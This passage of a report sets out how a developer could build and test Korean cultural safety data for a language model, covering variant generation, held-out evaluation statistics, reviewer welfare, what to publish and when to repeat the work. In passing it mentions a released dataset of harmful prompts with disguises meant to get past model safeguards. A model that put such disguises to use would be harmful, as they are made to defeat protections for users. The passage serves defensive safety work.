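- a harmless request that mentions the same group, custom or institution.

The writers can use templates with blanks for the malicious requests, so that the generator refuses less often and people write fewer complete harmful requests.

The model then writes 15 variants of each prompt, 12,000 in all, with the note in its instructions, changing the setting, wording and length. The judge that labels the variants also gets the note, so it doesn't need to have learned the fact in training. People check ten variants for each harm and rewrite the whole group if several are wrong. If faults were as common as in the sample *SEA-Guard*'s reviewers rated, nearly 1,000 of the variants would be poorly written and wrongly labelled.

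The new examples go into training alongside global safety data and general instructions. The developer should try more than one mixture, because in preliminary experiments for *SEA-Guard*, adding general safety data made the guard worse on cultural material. The developer should also test general abilities each time, since mathematics performance fell after training on MSafeTemp.

#### Testing on the harms set aside

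Of the 800 test prompts, 600 concern the 100 harms held out of training, and 200 are new prompts about harms in the training data. They include direct questions, longer tasks, the same tasks with the relevant fact supplied, and matching harmless prompts. Three local people judge every answer without being told whether it comes from the model before or after training.

If the model improves only on harms in the training data, what it learned hasn't transferred to other harms. The developer should then assume that harms nobody has listed remain a problem and spend more on collecting them. If the model also improves on harms held out of training, but only when the prompt supplies the relevant fact, it has learned how to respond but still lacks the facts. A search tool or a checked collection of local notes may then be a better investment than more training.

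With 100 harms, the test can detect only fairly large changes. If the trained model handles 60 of them properly, the Wilson interval runs from about 50% to 69%. Comparing results on the same harms before and after training can detect smaller changes. If 25 harms go from failure to success and nine go the other way, the calculation used earlier for matched prompts gives (25 − 9)/√34, or about 2.7, which would be unlikely to occur by chance.

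#### Looking after the people who do the work

Writing and judging this material can be upsetting, especially for people the slurs target. *SEA-Guard*'s reviewers earned $18 an hour and could opt out. MSafeTemp's reviewers worked unpaid, but they were all safety professionals, and their sessions stopped at 40 items or about half an hour. They could skip any item, and the researchers pointed them to counselling services.

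The Korean project should adopt these protections and pay people for items they skip, so that nobody loses money by refusing to read something. It should also let people choose which subjects they work on. Where the list covers insults to officials or other speech that local law punishes, contributors could be at risk if they are named. MSafeTemp's researchers set a good example by storing ratings under random codes and keeping contact details separate.

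#### Deciding what to publish

Neuwinger and colleagues released all of MSafeTemp, including the harmful prompts and the disguises meant to get past safeguards, so that other developers could fill the same gap and outsiders could check the work. Viewers must first accept a content warning. The researchers acknowledge that people could misuse the dataset, but they say the examples printed in their paper would give an attacker no practical help.

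Publishing a list of coded slurs that outsiders can't find elsewhere carries a further risk. A model's ignorance of a slur does protect people when the model would be the only way to learn it. A public list would remove that protection, because both models and bullies could learn the slurs from it. Publication would also spoil the 100 test harms, because later models could train on them or find them online.

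The developer could publish the method, the number of harms in each category, the results and most of the harmless prompts. Warnings that people need, such as how tenants lose jeonse deposits, should be public too. After asking the communities concerned, the developer could share the slurs and malicious requests with researchers who sign an agreement. The harms used for testing should stay private until the developer has replaced them.

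#### When to repeat the work

The 450 hours in reserve cover three smaller rounds of 150 hours each. The developer should retest as soon as there is a new version of the model, judge or guard, because a model that used to misunderstand a request may now be able to help with it. Local people should update the notes when the law changes, a new kind of fraud appears or there is a cluster of complaints. Even if none of these happens, the developer should return after about six months, since people invent new slurs and old ones lose their force.

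In each round, people who haven't seen the existing list report 50 recent harms. If 40 of the 50 are already in the training data, coverage of recent harms is probably between 67% and 89%, and the developer can wait longer before the next round. If only 10 are, the developer should start the next round sooner and look for contributors from groups that the first two teams missed. The developer can't use a test-set harm to measure transfer after training on it, so it should also set aside some new harms for testing in each round.
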